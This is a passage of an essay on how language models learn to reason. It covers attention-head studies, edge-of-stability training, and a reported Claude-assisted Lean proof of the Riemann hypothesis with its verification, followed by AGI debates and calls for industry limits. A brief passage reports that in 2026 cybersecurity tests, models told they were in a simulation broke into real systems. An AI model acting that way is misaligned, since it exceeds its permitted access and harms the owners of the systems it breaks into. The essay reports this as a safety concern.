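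Attention patterns have since been found to matter in real language models too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of openly available models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. In one task the model had to continue a repeated string. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply as certain attention heads learned to look at the previous token or copy an earlier one. When the researchers transferred the patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model saved before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is another example of mimicking, this time in models trained on ordinary text. The jump can't be an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, because probability is a continuous measure. Larger models learned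 the patterns sooner on average, and every run at the two largest sizes learned them. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and continuing a repeated string is much simpler than explaining a joke.

Researchers still use LEGO. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn it by gradient descent if it writes down each intermediate value. How long a chain the network can then solve depends on the algebra. In the version with signs, exactly one operation turns a given value into another, and a network trained on short chains can solve much longer ones. If the operations are shuffles of five objects, 24 of the 120 shuffles move the first object to any given position. The network then has more trouble focusing on the relevant clauses, and the proof covers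 only chains up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Training the network on its own solutions to longer chains can double the length it can solve each round.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*. They trained BERT and ALBERT on three similar LEGO tasks in succession. ALBERT reused what it had learned more effectively, but both networks forgot the earlier tasks almost completely, and both failed at problems that combined the tasks. Gradually mixing the training data fixed this for ALBERT but not for BERT, which kept using its shortcut. So varied data doesn't always force a network to find a general principle, and the network's design and the order of its training also matter.

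### Learning to ignore noise

Bubeck's toy model concerns what he called "the most basic element of reasoning", a unit that outputs zero until its input passes a certain level. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2023), Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues asked how a network learns to set that level.

Each example in their model is a list of d numbers, say 200. All of them contain random noise, mostly between −2 and 2, and one of them also contains a signal of 3 or −3. The network has to determine the sign of the signal without knowing where it is. It computes

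output = a⁺ × (sum of max(0, xᵢ + b)) + a⁻ × (sum of max(0, −xᵢ + b))

where the xᵢ are the numbers in the list. Training adjusts the two weights, a⁺ and a⁻, and the bias b.

If b is zero and the weights are 1 and −1, the formula adds up the list. The noise in 200 numbers typically adds up to about 14, positive or negative, which is far more than the signal of 3. If b is −2, the units output zero for any number between −2 and 2. The signal then contributes only about 1 on average, but the noise shrinks to about 1.5. The network therefore needs a negative bias, which gradient descent may or may not produce.

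The answer depends on the step size. The sharpness of a loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In classical theory, gradient descent is stable as long as the sharpness is below 2 divided by the step size. The loss (w − 3)² from the earlier example has a sharpness of 2, so its step size had to stay below 1. With a step size of 0.9, w jumps across the minimum each time but lands 20 percent closer to it, while with 1.1 it lands 20 percent further away.

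Neural network training often breaks this rule and still succeeds. The sharpness tends to rise to about 2 divided by the step size and stay near that value, while the loss fluctuates but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. It is possible because the curvature of the loss changes as the weights change, so oscillating weights can move into a flatter region.

Ahn and colleagues use a loss that depends on the product of two parameters, x and y, to show how large steps can change where training ends up. Near x = 0 the sharpness is about y², and each step multiplies x by roughly 1 − (step size × y²). With a step size of 0.1 and y = 5, that factor is −1.5, so x jumps to the other side of zero and lands farther away. But each jump also makes y a little smaller. Once y² is below 20, the jumps shrink and x approaches zero, and y ends at a value it would not have reached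 with small steps.

Something similar happens in the network that looks for the signal. The sum of its two weights bounces back and forth like x, which pushes the bias down. When the bias is zero, the sharpness is about d²/4π, which exceeds the limit once the step size passes 8π/d², or about 0.0006 for d = 200. With smaller steps, the bias stays very close to zero and the network never learns to ignore the noise, while larger steps make the bias clearly negative. In the experiments, the bias changed noticeably at a step size of 0.0025 but not at 0.00025 or 0.000025, even though the researchers compensated for small steps by taking more of them. The drop can be modest. For a step size of 10π/d², just above the transition, the theory guarantees only that the bias ends up below −0.087.

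This excited Bubeck because engineers usually try to get rid of instability, but here the network could not learn without it. However, Ahn and colleagues' proof covers a simplified version of the equations, which closely matches the early training of a two-layer network with three adjustable numbers. They did not explain how a network solves the full problem, in which it also has to discover what kind of pattern to look for. They saw biases fall in a similar way in a deep image-recognition network, so the effect is probably not limited to the simple model.

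The toy model is still far from explaining the abilities of GPT-4. It has no attention heads and no language, and its transition depends on the step size, whereas Bubeck's example from Google concerned model size. The formula partly connects the two, since at a fixed step size of 0.0006 a network would cross the threshold when d reached about 205. But d is the length of the list as well as a measure of the network's size, and nobody has derived a similar formula for translation or jokes.

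Later work has made the theory of the edge of stability more general without closing this gap. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, considers networks with many more parameters than training examples, whose best solutions form a continuous surface instead of a single point. Under certain conditions, the parameters bounce from one side of the surface to the other while drifting along it toward flatter regions, and eventually settle on it. Gan notes that practical models seem to meet the most important condition, but that no theory explains why. It is also still unclear why sharpness rises to the edge.

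## New knowledge, general intelligence and the consequences for society

Bubeck proposed a test of intelligence that he thought would leave "no ambiguity". A model would pass by discovering something new, such as by proving a theorem that no human knew how to prove. GPT-4 could not do this, partly because it was so bad at planning. Bubeck thought it plausible that a later model would pass the test.

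The test is less clear-cut than he suggested. In 2025, GPT-5 "found" solutions to Erdős's problems that people had already published. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was a safer choice, because number theorists would have noticed a solution. Bubeck imagined GPT-5 proving it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but with concepts that no human can understand. He guessed that the hypothesis would then be proven, but asked whether that was "really what we human beings wanted". Mathematics, he said, is also "a language between humans".

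### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean.

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by comparing the actual number of primes up to n with the number expected if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the two numbers differ by not much more than √n. Up to one million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000.

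Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function's zeros all lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the strip's center line, where the real part is 1/2.

Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, but it would also accept a valid proof of a wrongly written statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out such an error within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several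 checkers, written by other programmers in different languages, also checked the proof in case the kernel had a bug. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Bubeck correctly predicted the problem, the language and mathematicians' acceptance of a proof that no one could yet explain, but he was wrong about the model. GPT-5 was superseded without proving the hypothesis, and the model that proved it belonged to a rival of OpenAI, Bubeck's employer by then.

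He had also left out the human's contribution. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of Alpöge's announcement, where he says that he steered the work toward the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline covers about six weeks and begins with an argument that OpenAI had published. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). So the Riemann proof is very strong evidence that AI can help produce new knowledge, but the model did not work alone.

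### Reading the proof

Alpöge released no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) announced the proof on his blog, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, alongside two other AI-assisted results, both about fluids. He listed the three by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last, though he noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

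It quickly became shorter. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines.

The outline is also fairly clear by now. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components, which do three main jobs:

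1. The longest part shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below roughly √x on stretches of the number line that begin as far out as one likes. The bound works in one direction only, so the sums may still be very negative.
2. A zero to the right of the center line would eventually push such a sum above the bound. There are therefore no zeros on the right.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the center line, so there are none on the left either.

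The first job is the difficult one, since the second and third use methods that number theorists know well. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest but does not derive the key arithmetic estimate. Both works still depend on the Lean code for that estimate.

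Bubeck worried about concepts that no human could understand, but the first job relies on tools that human mathematicians invented, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. The main obstacles to understanding the argument seem to be its length and the number of specialties it draws on. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. They are trying, and hundreds came when the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on December 1, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

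An earlier result shows that specialists can succeed in understanding an AI proof. In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. This means the number of primes up to x can differ from the prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶ that is 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis, ignoring smaller factors in both cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof was 199 pages long and came with a Lean version. Specialists understood the argument within two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one of them, Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn had an advantage, since the proof relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

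A readable proof may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### What mathematicians wanted

Bubeck's question about what people want from a proof became a public dispute in 2026. On September 3, Tao (2026) argued that an AI solution could stop a problem from leading to further advances. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, which matters little for weather forecasting because engineers already know well what their simulations can do. OpenAI announced its solution to the problem five days later. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who compared the moment to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the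 computer Deep Blue.

On September 11, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

OpenAI conceded part of this in October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand them. This resembles the distinction Bubeck drew in 2023 between a proof and what people want from a proof.

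The medalists' argument is a convincing criticism of how companies choose and publish problems, but a weaker reason to regret the answers. Many number theory papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their results now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. It is also hard to say when mathematicians have reached the real goal. According to Boston Review, some philosophers think understanding a proof means reconstructing its underlying plan, while others think it means having certain abilities. On the first view, mathematicians already understand a good deal of the Riemann proof.

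Before any of this, Bubeck had defended the motion in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024) that current methods of scaling up language models were enough to produce the new proof techniques that major open conjectures require. Tom McCoy, a Yale researcher, opposed it. Events have favored Bubeck's side but don't settle the motion, because developers have changed how they train models since 2024. The motion's example, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find (P ≠ NP), is still open.

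### Two kinds of general intelligence

Near the end of the interview, Llorens distinguished lowercase AGI, meaning broad competence, from uppercase AGI, the field's long-term goal, which he compared to a "sacred cow". Bubeck said GPT-4 had the lowercase kind because it could reason about any topic, use tools, and interact with people and an environment. He said it would qualify for the uppercase kind if it also had memory and could learn.

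Bubeck left the discovery of new knowledge out of this definition, although he had just suggested that it might be the real test of intelligence. A model could therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not meet his definition of uppercase AGI.

**Memory.** Bubeck found GPT-4's lack of memory between sessions "emotionally hard to take", because he had developed a kind of relationship with the system and it remembered none of their good times. Arguably, intelligence doesn't require this kind of memory. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he still did well on intelligence tests. He could not have held most jobs, though, and Bubeck was describing a long-term goal rather than a minimum requirement. Developers have since dealt with much of his complaint. ChatGPT began to save notes about its users in 2024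 and to draw on their past conversations in 2025. The software adds old text to the model's context without changing the model's parameters, and this helps only if the software picks the right text.

**Learning.** Bubeck's example was an API, a set of commands through which one program uses another. GPT-4 could use a made-up API as soon as somebody described it, but the next day the user had to describe it again. The only lasting remedy was to retrain the model. Better memory might be enough in this example, and Bubeck said that the problems of memory and learning were closely related. But notes are a poor substitute for skill. A violinist can't replace a year of practice by reading a diary of it. To acquire that kind of skill, a network has to change its parameters without losing its existing abilities, which is still difficult, as the forgetting in Redman and colleagues' LEGO experiments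 showed.

Some researchers believe that general intelligence requires experience of the physical world. Bubeck saw no problem with an intelligent being that lived only in the digital world. The best argument against him is that words such as "heavy" get part of their meaning from lifting things, and that text records only some of what people learn this way. The Riemann proof shows that a system without a body can contribute to the most difficult intellectual work. But mathematics is the easiest case, because a computer can check a proof without physical experiments, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

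Bubeck noted that GPT-4 had no aims beyond producing the next token, and thought the question of whether this mattered was mostly philosophical. The question also has a practical side, because choosing a problem is a large part of science. Alpöge, who had cared about the Riemann hypothesis since childhood, was the one who decided to work on it. By 2026 models could pursue a goal through a very long series of steps, but people still usually supplied the goal. Pursuing a supplied goal may be enough for intelligence, since engineers who work on assigned projects are still considered intelligent.

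**Universality and optimality.** Bubeck thought that people wrongly expected AGI to cope with any environment, and to do so in the best possible way. Humans do neither, he said, and a small change in their surroundings can confuse them for a week. But "general" needs some standard, and a standard can refer to all environments without requiring perfection in any of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007:

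intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the average reward that a system earns in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no general method can find K. The sum still shows that universality can be treated as a matter of degree instead of a requirement, which is compatible with Bubeck's point.

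Recent results in mathematics also support him. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release, and Leech and colleagues report that it claimed full or partial solutions to 372 of them, or about 9 percent. The first Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as necessary. These systems are neither universal nor optimal, but it would be odd to deny them intelligence for that reason.

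### Experiments without a sandbox

Llorens asked whether a model could learn from text what people learn by interacting with the world. Bubeck thought the existing way of training models would be a big limitation once people wanted them to discover new facts. He proposed connecting a model to a simulator during training. If the model needed more data of some kind, it could run an experiment to produce it, much as a baby does when playing with a ball.

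Training with automatic checks, as in DeepSeek-R1, is a limited version of this idea. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Lean can check every proof definitively, but a new way of training a model may do well on every available test and still have a hidden flaw.

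Bubeck was uneasy about his own proposal. If the experiments included running code and using the internet, he said, it was "not hard to imagine what could go wrong". Yet earlier in the interview he had praised the new Bing for searching the web when it needed information. He may have seen a difference between a finished product that looks things up and a system that improves itself by acting online, but he didn't explain it.

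Llorens brought up safeguards, saying that systems with goals would need serious sandboxing (running them where they can't affect anything outside) and alignment (making sure they pursue what people intend). Bubeck answered "Absolutely" and went on to universality without proposing any safeguards. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems, as Anthropic described in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents".

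Later events also support his worry about the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge announced his proof. Many forecasters update their estimates only occasionally, so those dates probably overstate the surprise. Even so, they were too late, as were Bubeck's forecasts from his student days.

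Llorens finally asked whether AI should aim to complement people. Bubeck declined to give his view because he thought the community should decide where society wanted to go. He added that researchers should keep the long-term goal in mind during their daily technical work, and hoped that everyone would "know a lot more a year from now". It was reasonable for one researcher not to speak for society, but the technical work continued in the meantime and favored some answers over others.

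A public discussion followed. In the month of the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits.

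By late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted laboratories to agree on common limits for AI models and not to cross them until they understood their models' behavior better, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, backed him. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is usually e raised to the average loss, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI has published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these scores must use another scale.

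A shared number would make laboratories easier to compare, but a steady fall in the loss does not show when a particular ability will emerge. Pachocki would therefore use other measurements too. He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.
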